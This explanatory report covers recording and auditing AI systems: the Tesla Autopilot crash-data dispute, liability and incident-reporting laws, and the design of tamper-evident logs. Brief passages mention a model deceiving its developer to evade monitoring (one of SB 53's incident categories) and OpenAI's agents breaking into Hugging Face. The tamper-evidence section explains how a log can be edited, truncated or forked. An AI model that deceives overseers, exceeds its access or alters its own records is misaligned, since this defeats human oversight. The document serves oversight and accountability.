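A 2019 crash in Florida showed what can go wrong when the manufacturer holds the data. On 25 April, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires an attentive driver, so a rule like Regulation 157 would not have covered it. McGee had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

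The car's Autopilot computer compiled a "snapshot", a package of data from which Tesla can make a video showing what the car detected and planned. According to Electrek (2025), the snapshot included sensor video and data from the car's internal network, and the car sent it to Tesla within about three minutes. The engineer Philip Koopman said on a panel covered by Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla "phones home" after a crash with operating data, including whether Autopilot was on.

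Thadani and Siddiqui reported in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt of the data and the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion. That left Tesla with the only readily usable copy. The remains of the car's copy were on a computer that the Florida Highway Patrol had taken from the wreck.

About two months after the crash, a police investigator brought the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that it was corrupted. The technician later testified that the Autopilot computer had never been switched on, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had been transmitting data. Switching the computer on risked starting automatic processes, including software updates, that might overwrite the snapshot.

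The victims' side formally asked Tesla for the data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it then searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. By its account, neither search found the snapshot, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent it.

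In August 2024, the victims' lawyers obtained the computers from the police. They opposed simply powering up the Autopilot unit, and eventually agreed with Tesla on how to copy its contents. A hacker known as greentheonly, who had years of experience with Tesla computers, examined the copy and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

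Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along. It called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy", and he told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden data that helped its case. The victims' lawyers believed Tesla had withheld the data deliberately. A Tesla software engineer and manager testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database.

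Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. In April 2025, she refused to punish Tesla by ruling against it on the whole case or on whether the car was defective. She instead ordered Tesla to pay the victims' reasonable costs for recovering and testing the data, because of its "negligent failure" to find and produce it.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) treats it as undisputed that the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither sounded a warning nor braked automatically. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car did not indicate why. The video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet, less than two seconds away at 62 mph, and a pedestrian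 at about 116 feet, less than a second and a half away. The victims' lawyers also said that separate log data, which Tesla had produced late, showed the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from over 350 feet away.

A recorder limited to events like those in Regulation 157 could have shown when Autopilot was on, but would not have shown that the car detected the pedestrian.

Both sides used the video at trial. The victims' lawyers argued that the car detected the danger but did not warn McGee. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

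It's hard to know how much the missing data affected the verdict. An anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant impact. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the jury should not have heard evidence about its data handling. Tesla also noted that the court had ruled out using that conduct to justify punitive damages, because it happened after the injuries.

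The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

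The victims recovered the snapshot only because the police had kept a physical computer for more than five years. The hospital has no such computer, since the model runs entirely on the supplier's machines. Even for a car, keeping the computer may no longer be enough. According to greentheonly, Tesla has restricted access so much that data from a similar crash today would be unrecoverable.

### When a defendant does not disclose

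The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) would have put the victims in a stronger position. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule.

Under Article 9, injured people first have to present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. A court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant does not, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption, and the injured person still has to prove the damage and, normally, that the defect caused it.

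Judge Bloom refused to impose a similar penalty on Tesla partly because the victims had not proved bad faith. The directive's presumption does not depend on bad faith, so it might also apply to a company that could not find its own data. A European court might still have declined to apply the presumption in *Benavides*, since the victims had all the data three months before the trial.

A defendant can't disclose evidence it never recorded, which seems to reward keeping fewer logs. The directive partly offsets this incentive by also requiring courts to presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Its recitals (the explanatory preamble) give the example of a product without legally required logging. Once the AI Act's duties begin, a supplier that ignores Article 12 could therefore find it harder to defend itself in court. If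 technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the injured person shows that they are likely.

People generally have three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But a supplier that keeps logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months may have lawfully deleted them long before the deadline to sue.

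### Incident reports from frontier developers

Some American states impose separate duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

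The law defines four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Developers lose control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

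The first three all require actual harm, so a serious near miss may not count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a new state body called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the law.

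Neither law is likely to apply to the hospital's misjudged letter. Matias and Zhang criticise New York's law for judging risk by the resources used to train a model, when an agent's autonomy, tools and setting may matter more. They also point out that developers who release a model's weights cannot observe what happens when others run it. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which in principle would include organisations like the hospital.

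GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, raises the more basic problem that a report does not guarantee an independent investigation. Its main example is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited, and left important questions open.

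GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specify which data developers must preserve. It says reporting should also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular agents. Developers would plan fixes, and someone would check that the fixes are made and would share the lessons across the industry. Governments would try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting, to encourage early and frank reports.

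The preservation rule matters most for the design of a recorder, because even full legal powers cannot recover an assembled context that nobody saved. In *Benavides*, Tesla had the data but said its usual searches did not find them, so a good rule would require companies to be able to find the data as well as keep them.

### Burden, secrecy and privacy

For text systems, staff time, security and legal advice on whether an event is reportable usually cost more than storage. Six months of structured log entries for the hospital's scores would take up only about 175 megabytes. Staff, security and legal costs are hardest for small suppliers to bear, which is a reason to keep the mandatory list short and the reporting forms simple. Matias and Zhang also propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

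Companies may also worry that a fuller record will help someone sue them. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, warns that product liability could make it harder for companies to gather incident reports. Many already collect complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same functions, but don't call them incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

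Business groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the Tesla verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding new safety technology. The brief's argument concerns the car's design, its warnings and the size of the award, so it offers little reason to oppose recording. A good record can also help a defendant, as Tesla said the record in this case did. Safe harbours could reduce the fear of reporting, but they should not let a company withhold the underlying data from an injured person.

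Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold logs from the public than from an investigator. The instructions sent to a model may reveal years of design work, and a log of failed attacks may help future attackers. The Product Liability Directive lets courts protect confidential information while using it as evidence, and California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Industry also has reasons to share some information, and *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls for timely notification of "the right sets of actors".

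Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Six months of full records would hold about 364,000 patients' letters, nearly all of them irrelevant to any accident. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Keeping everything for three years in case someone sues would be hard to justify under that rule. The hospital could keep full letters for a shorter period and a smaller set of fields for longer, and suspend deletion for any patient who is harmed or complains. It would still lose some evidence when harm emerges late. If the law specified the fields, as GovAI proposes for frontier developers, the hospital would know what it could safely delete.

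## Capturing and storing the record

The recorder's location limits what the hospital can learn from the record.

### Where the recorder sits

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the component | The full assembled context, including the supplier's additions, and the exact model version | What the customer's software did with the answer |
| Software that calls the component | The text sent, the settings, the reply and how the program read it | The supplier's additions, and calls from programs without a recorder |
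| Tools | The command that ran and its effect | Actions that stopped before the tool or went around it |
| Network | Time, size and destination of each request, including failed ones | Encrypted content, and anything that stays on one machine |

The hospital can't install a recorder inside the supplier's model, so it only gets the records the supplier shares. Some suppliers now share more. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that sends records of model calls and agent runs to customers' own monitoring tools. The supplier still produces these records of its own system.

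An organisation that runs its own agent can build the recorder into the agent software. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which computes an agent's current state from its log. The agent can't run without the log, so the log is hard to neglect. Badly written code can still contact the outside world without logging the contact, and the system may only catch this when someone replays the run.

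For the hospital, the natural place for the recorder is the triage program, which handles the letter, the instructions and the reply. Adding a recorder to such software takes substantial engineering time for each new AI framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The open-source project, which publishes common formats for monitoring data, has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

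CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends tools that work without code changes when nobody can change the program. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of one such tool, which uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the operating system. The tool captures request rates, errors, delays and the links between services. These measurements can show that the hospital made a call, but not whether the letter was complete.

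A single recorder's log doesn't show what the recorder missed. Bindschaedler and colleagues built theirs to intercept tool calls, and they acknowledge that it misses any action that bypasses the interception point, such as when an agent writes a script that contacts a database directly. But if the hospital's network recorder counts 2,000 requests and its triage program logs 1,998, someone knows to look for the other two. If each recorder independently missed 1% of calls, either one alone would miss 20 letters a day, while both would miss the same letter about once in five days.

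Two recorders also describe the same event differently. The triage program sent letter R-7706 twice because the first request timed out. OpenTelemetry's conventions call for one entry that covers the whole operation, including automatic retries (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). That entry gives an accurate waiting time, but it can hide that the supplier may have processed the letter twice. A network recorder would show both requests, which could explain a duplicate purchase by an agent that places orders.

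The two recorders need separate disks, power and administrators, or one fault may stop both, as happened to the two recorders on Swissair 111.

### Linking and ordering events

Monitoring software usually stores each step as a *span*, an entry with a start and end time, and groups the spans of one job into a *trace*. Every span in a trace holds the same identifier. When the hospital scans a letter, it would create an identifier and pass it through the triage program to the booking system.

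The link breaks if one program fails to pass the identifier on. DZone describes this happening between services that use different monitoring software. Engineers then have to work out whether two timestamps differ because of a time zone or because one event came first. If an old booking system can't store the hospital's identifier, the triage program can store the booking system's own appointment number instead. It should also keep the identifier the supplier returns with each reply. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI can find the relevant logs when a user's complaint includes the conversation identifier.

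Investigators also want to know which event caused which. In ActiveGraph, each event can point to the one that triggered it. Nakajima demonstrates this with a run that researches three companies using stored responses and produces 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace a revenue figure in the log back to the model request that produced it. The pointers show which event triggered a piece of software, but not which sentence in the context influenced the model.

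Timestamps are less reliable than pointers because clocks differ. Suppose the supplier's log has a request arriving at 09:14:04 and a reply leaving at 09:14:05. The hospital sent its first request at 09:14:03 and its second at 09:14:07, and received the reply to the second at 09:14:09. Going by the timestamps alone, the supplier's entry seems to belong to the first request, which timed out.

A shared identifier would show that it belongs to the second. The investigator can then estimate the clock error. The request can't have arrived before the hospital sent it, so the supplier's clock is at least three seconds slow. The reply can't have left after the hospital received it, so the clock is at most four seconds slow. The investigator can correct the supplier's other entries from around that time by adding 3.5 seconds, give or take half a second plus any rounding.

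Agents often run several tools at once, and then even a perfect clock may not give a meaningful order. Bindschaedler and colleagues pass all events through a single writer, which numbers them as they arrive. Events that ran together can also share a group tag. Without the tag, an investigator might assume that an agent saw the result of event 41 before it started event 42, when it had started both at the same time.

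### Long contexts

A language model can only read a limited amount of text at once. When a job approaches the limit, agent software often drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. A log of the full conversation then includes text the model no longer receives. If a user wrote "don't touch the live database" early on and the summary left it out, the log would make it look as though the model ignored the instruction.

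The recorder may also shorten the text. Monitoring services limit the size of an entry, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* allow software to truncate messages before storing them. A truncated record omits part of what the model received, and an investigator might blame the scanner for losing a page that the model read.

To avoid both mistakes, the recorder should save the exact context the software sent in each call. It should also keep the original messages and any summary that replaced them, and mark each place where it cut its own copy.

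### When the recorder fails

Disks fill up and logging services go down, so designers must decide in advance whether the component should stop or continue unrecorded. Monitoring software normally lets the work continue. Bindschaedler and colleagues made the same choice for one part of their system. If the system can't reach the outside service that holds fingerprints of the log, the agent keeps working and a longer stretch of the log stays exposed to tampering.

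Stopping is safer for the record but can cause harm. The hospital can reasonably fall back on sending unscored letters to a nurse, but at two minutes a letter, a full day's outage would take about 67 hours of nursing time. It would be better to write entries to a local disk first and copy them elsewhere later, so that the component has to stop only if the local disk fails too. An agent could keep reading files without a recorder, but it should not delete data or spend money.

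If software logs an action only after it finishes, a crash can leave no record of the action that caused it. The recorder should therefore save the proposed action before it runs and the result afterwards. Investigators who find an entry without a result then know that the action may have run.

Waiting for the recorder adds little delay compared with the two seconds the hospital's model took to answer. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests on one computer, the full system typically added about 48 millionths of a second per event, although the slowest 1% took around 30 thousandths of a second or more.

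### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the fields in a record shared names, so different programs can read it. The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran found that everything there still had the status "Development", which means names can change.

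The conventions have changed often. Greptime (2026) lists revisions in five successive releases, including a new name for the field that identifies the supplier. The project also abandoned separate events for each message because long conversations produced too many of them and they were hard to search. Records kept for years should include the version of the conventions they follow.

The only fields OpenTelemetry always requires for a model call are the operation type and the provider's name, and that name may be wrong if one company passes requests to another's model. Separate fields record the model the customer requested and the model that answered. This separation is useful because a general model name can refer to different dated versions, but OpenTelemetry only recommends recording the model that answered.

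The conventions leave out content by default, which is the biggest problem for investigators. Instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results are optional. OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for this, including storage costs, regulation and the need to restrict access. But if the hospital turned on standard recording with the default settings, its record for R-7706 might contain the time, the model's name and the length of the text, but not the letter or the score.

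Even the input's length, which an investigator might use to check whether a page was missing, can mislead. Models measure length in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Holloran points out that OpenAI's input count includes text reused from a cache, while Anthropic's leaves it out. The conventions call for the full total, but a program that copies Anthropic's figure unchanged could make a complete letter look as if pages were missing.

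For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. The April 2026 version still listed a common format for those references as work to be done.

### How much space the record takes

Suppose each letter's record takes up 20 kB. For comparison, take a company that runs 1,000 agent jobs a day at 5 MB each.

| Period | Hospital | Agent service |
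|---|---|---|
| One day | 40 MB | 5 GB |
| Six weeks | 1.7 GB | 210 GB |
| One year | 14.6 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Three years | 44 GB | 5.5 TB |

Three years of the hospital's records would fit on a cheap memory stick. Adding scanned images, at 200 kB a letter, would bring the yearly total to about 160 GB, so it may be better to keep the images in the scanning system and store only a link and a hash.

The agent service needs 125 times as much space as the hospital, and 5 MB a job may be too low. Agent software usually resends the whole conversation with every call. If each of 100 steps adds 10 kB, the conversation reaches 1 MB, but saving the full context at every step takes 10 kB × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 50 MB. The recorder can avoid this by storing each message once and keeping a list of which messages each call contained.

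### Recording everything or only some of it

Continuous recording is the safest way to preserve evidence, but it can produce more data than people can handle. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes a coding agent's output as "a wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to understand. Staff may then filter the record so heavily that they discard something an investigator later needs.

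A rolling buffer keeps only recent data and saves it permanently when an event triggers a save, as a car's crash recorder does. This works when a failure is easy to detect, such as a timeout or a garbled reply, but a wrong score in the right format doesn't trigger a save. With a 25-hour buffer like an aircraft's, the hospital would have lost the letter of 3 March by the next day, five weeks before the patient's emergency admission.

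Random sampling takes little storage and represents ordinary performance fairly, but it usually misses the case that someone wants to investigate. If the hospital kept a random 1% of its letters, it would have a 1% chance of having kept a given letter it later needed to investigate. Even if ten letters led to harm, the chance of having kept at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%.

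A recorder needs to sample agent activity by whole run rather than by individual call. The agent in Nakajima's example made 151 model and tool calls. If a recorder kept each call independently with 90% probability, it would have about one chance in eight million of keeping all of them.

Software may also decide whether to keep a trace when the trace starts, before its outcome is known. OpenTelemetry recommends that any separate program for storing content run whether or not the trace is kept, so a hospital could keep only a sample of its performance data and still store every letter.

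Continuous recording costs the hospital so little to store that it has little financial reason to sample. The agent service could keep a short entry for every action, the full content of risky runs, and a random sample of the rest. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases.

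### Limiting what an auditor sees

Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit the record, and much of the protection depends on how the hospital stores it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event, the *payload*, and store it separately from a short metadata entry that includes an event number, the time, the tool's name and a hash of the payload. Technicians can then look for missing entries or slow replies without reading anyone's letter.

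Metadata can still reveal sensitive information, such as the fact that a named patient's letter went to a cancer clinic. The hash can also reveal a short payload. If the payload were only a score from 1 to 5, anyone with the hash could hash all five possible scores and see which one matched. Adding a secret random value to the payload before hashing prevents this.

Redacting sensitive details before storage gives the strongest protection, but the software may also remove evidence, such as a date that made a symptom urgent. Investigators then could not tell whether the model had received the date. It seems better to encrypt the original and redact any shared copies, at least while an investigation is still likely.

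Encryption can also limit how much an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues start with one master key, and use it to derive a key for each batch of events and then a key for each event:

- batch key = HKDF(master key, batch number)
- event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

HKDF is a standard function that makes a new key from an old one and a label, and nobody can feasibly recover the old key from the new one. An auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 receives three event keys, which can't decrypt the other 997 payloads. The auditor decrypts the three payloads and checks them against the hashes in the metadata.

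This protection fails if the auditor obtains the batch key. The event numbers are in the readable metadata and the function is public, so the auditor can derive every event key in the batch. If the hospital used one batch per day, an auditor who obtained the key for 3 March through a court order could read all 2,000 letters from that day. The master key would open the entire archive. As Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, the scheme works when the parties cooperate, but not when someone can compel the operator to hand over the higher-level keys. Smaller batches would expose fewer letters if a batch key were disclosed, but they would not help if the master key were disclosed.

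Derived keys also make deletion harder. If a patient asks the hospital to erase a letter, destroying its event key achieves nothing, because the hospital can derive the key again. Destroying the batch key, along with any means of deriving it again, would make the whole day's letters unreadable, including any that an investigator still needs. The hospital could first re-encrypt the other letters under new keys, or give every letter an unrelated random key from the start. Random keys of 32 bytes each would take only 64 kB a day, but the hospital would have to protect and back up the list. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under data protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the metadata still reveals.

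### When the supplier's copy expires

The supplier may hold the only copy of some evidence, such as instructions it added to the letter, and may soon delete it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Under a 30-day rule, the supplier's log of the letter from 3 March would have expired on 2 April, a week before the emergency admission.

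Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation needs more time. An extension only helps if someone requests one before the logs expire. The hospital could negotiate a longer default period, or check a sample of letters every week and ask the supplier to preserve the logs for any that look wrong.

Some contracts leave no retention period to extend. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default, except where the law required it. A hospital has good reason to want such an agreement, because it prevents another company from storing patients' letters by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest restricting who can have these agreements. A hospital that signs one should record every call in full, since the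 supplier will probably have no copy to compare with the hospital's own.

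## Making alterations to the record detectable

The hospital writes its own record of letter R-7706 and keeps it on its own computers. After the patient's emergency admission on 9 April, someone with access could change "Human review: none" to "Nurse reviewed, 09:20", and an investigator reading the database in May would see nothing unusual. Software can make such a change detectable, though it can't stop a determined insider from making it. Few systems now make changes detectable. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches to recording agents' actions and found tamper-evident records in only two.

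### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same log entry always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. An investigator with a trustworthy copy of an entry's hash can therefore hash the entry again and compare the two to see whether it has changed. A hash stored next to the entry is much less useful, because whoever changes the entry can replace the hash too.

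A *hash chain* ties the entries together. The hash of each entry covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

- hash 1 = H(entry 1, fixed starting value)
- hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
- hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

If someone edits entry 2, hash 2 no longer matches, and correcting hash 2 makes hash 3 wrong. To hide the edit, they have to recompute every later hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log of this kind, with a program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

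Anyone who controls the whole log can easily recompute the hashes. At the speed of Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, rebuilding 100,000 entries would take about five seconds. A forger could also cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks complete. To detect either change, a checker needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source the forger can't alter.

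Adding a secret key to the calculation stops forgers who don't have the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the checker detected tampering in all 500 trials, which used ten-entry logs and covered five kinds of tampering. But the hospital's own administrators may well have the key. Digital signatures let outsiders check who signed a log, but they have the same weakness, because the hospital could rewrite its log and sign it again.

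In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey described a partial solution in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine. After writing each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of the key and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work backwards to the earlier keys, so they can't forge entries 1 to 500. The trusted machine can compute every key from the first one and check the log.

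The intruder can still delete those entries. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can only reveal a deletion when the trusted machine next checks the log. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. The intruder can also write whatever they like from entry 501 onwards. The scheme depends on someone other than the hospital running the trusted machine, because a hospital that ran both machines could forge the whole log.

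### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against the end of a chain means recomputing every later link. A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a batch has eight entries, and call their hashes A to H:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| Pairs | AB = hash(A, B); CD = hash(C, D); EF = hash(E, F); GH = hash(G, H) |
| Fours | ABCD = hash(AB, CD); EFGH = hash(EF, GH) |
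| Root | hash(ABCD, EFGH) |

The root depends on all eight entries and their order. Suppose R-7706 is the third entry, and an investigator already has a trustworthy copy of the root. To prove that the entry belongs to the batch, the hospital hands over the entry and three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The investigator then:

1. hashes the entry to get C;
2. combines C with D to get CD;
3. combines AB with CD to get ABCD;
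4. combines ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with the root.

If someone had added a nurse's review to the entry, C and everything computed from it would be different. The investigator learns nothing about the other seven patients except a few hashes.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover. Six hashes are enough for 64 entries and seven for 128, so a batch of 100 needs seven, which take up 224 bytes. All 2,000 letters from one day would need eleven. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs only a 3 KB proof. At 2,000 letters a day, the hospital would take about 110 years to send that many.

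The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, first published as a specification in 2013. Web browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, so a company that issues one to an impostor puts users at risk. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that site owners can watch for any they didn't request. Its tree is essentially the one proposed in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*.

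An investigator can also check that these logs have only been added to. Suppose the investigator saved the root when a log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The log's operator supplies the hashes ABCD, EF and GH. The investigator computes hash(ABCD, EF) to get the old root, then combines EF with GH, and ABCD with the result, to get the new one. If these match the saved root and the current root, the first six entries are unchanged.

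### Lodging the root outside

The tree has the same weakness as the chain, since a forger who controls everything can rebuild it. *Anchoring* fixes this by lodging a fingerprint of the record with an outside party, so that later changes can be detected. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the recorder closes a batch after every 100 events, computes its Merkle root, and combines it with the previous fingerprint:

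new fingerprint = hash(Merkle root of this batch, previous fingerprint)

Only each batch's fingerprint and a link to the previous one leave the organisation. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next fingerprint won't match the remaining records.

Anchoring also exposes a *fork*, in which the operator keeps two histories and shows a different one to each reader. The hospital might show the patient's lawyer a log with no nurse's review and the regulator a log with one. Each log could have a valid chain and tree, so neither reader would notice anything wrong alone. But if both compare their copies with the anchored fingerprint, only one will match.

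Entries can be altered undetected until the next fingerprint is sent. An intruder can rewrite everything recorded since the last one, and an operator who wants more time to edit can delay the next. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having an outsider watch for late fingerprints. The gap between fingerprints would have mattered little for R-7706, because if the hospital had lodged one on the evening of 3 March, it would have been in place five weeks before anyone had a reason to change the entry.

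The hospital can still delete old letters without breaking the chain, as long as it keeps the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, and adds an entry recording the erasure. An investigator can later confirm that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but cannot read the content.

### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

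Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder in five configurations, starting with a plain text log and then adding their structured fields, a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring one at a time. A program generated artificial agent activity in runs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 events, and they repeated the speed measurements 30 times. They also replayed five real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, but these contained only 38 events in total.

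To test detection, they tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two events. The table gives the number of positions at which each configuration caught the change:

| Change | Plain log or fields only | With chain | With trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
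| Swap events | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Show a second history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The chain missed changes to the final event because no later event held its hash, but the tree caught them because the recorder had saved that hash when it closed the batch. This only works if the forger can't rebuild the tree, so the outside copy is still necessary. The 10,000 events divide exactly into batches of 100, so the test seems not to have covered an event in a batch that was still open.

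These results are close to the mathematical predictions. They are good evidence that the program works as designed, but little evidence of what would go wrong in a real organisation. The simulated forger made four known kinds of change and didn't adapt. The tests didn't include, for example, a stolen key or an attack on a bug in how the software formats entries before hashing them. The detection and search tests each ran once.

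The search results depend on the log's structured fields rather than on hashing. The five searches were for a safety check, a delegated action, a poisoned document, the calls that followed it, and the full sequence of causes. Structured queries found exactly the right events in all five cases, while text search of the plain log couldn't reconstruct the sequence. In another scenario, where an agent acted on the live system by mistake, a text search for the test environment returned two events, one of them relevant, and the structured query returned only the relevant one. The configuration with fields and no hashing did just as well as the full system, so an organisation that mainly wants faster investigations could start with the fields.

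In the final scenario, two organisations disputed whether an agent's action was authorised. Every configuration contained the answer, but only the one anchored to a blockchain let a neutral party check it without trusting either side. The researchers didn't test any other way of anchoring, so this doesn't show that a blockchain works better than the alternatives.

The full system added little overhead. Plain logging took 20 millionths of a second and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 48 millionths and 512 bytes, an increase of about 27 millionths of a second and 240 bytes. The extra time comes from the hash chain. The structured fields take up most of the extra space, and hashing and batching account for only 36 of the 240 bytes, or 72 kB a day for the hospital. On the real coding runs, the full system added about 14 millionths of a second.

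Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a *layer-2 network*, a cheaper system built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers measured the computation for 100 transactions on a free test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. They estimate a cost of $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the layer-2 rate, the hospital would pay about 5 cents a day.

Smaller batches shorten the exposed period but cost more. At one event per second, batches of ten leave events exposed for about ten seconds and cost $23 per 100,000 events, while batches of 1,000 leave them exposed for 17 minutes and cost 23 cents. The hospital sends letters much more slowly, so a batch of 100 could take over an hour to fill. The hospital would do better to send a fingerprint at fixed times, whether or not the batch is full.

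### Where to lodge the root

The right place depends on who might later dispute the record, and whom they would trust.

| Method | What the reader has to trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage | Internal audits |
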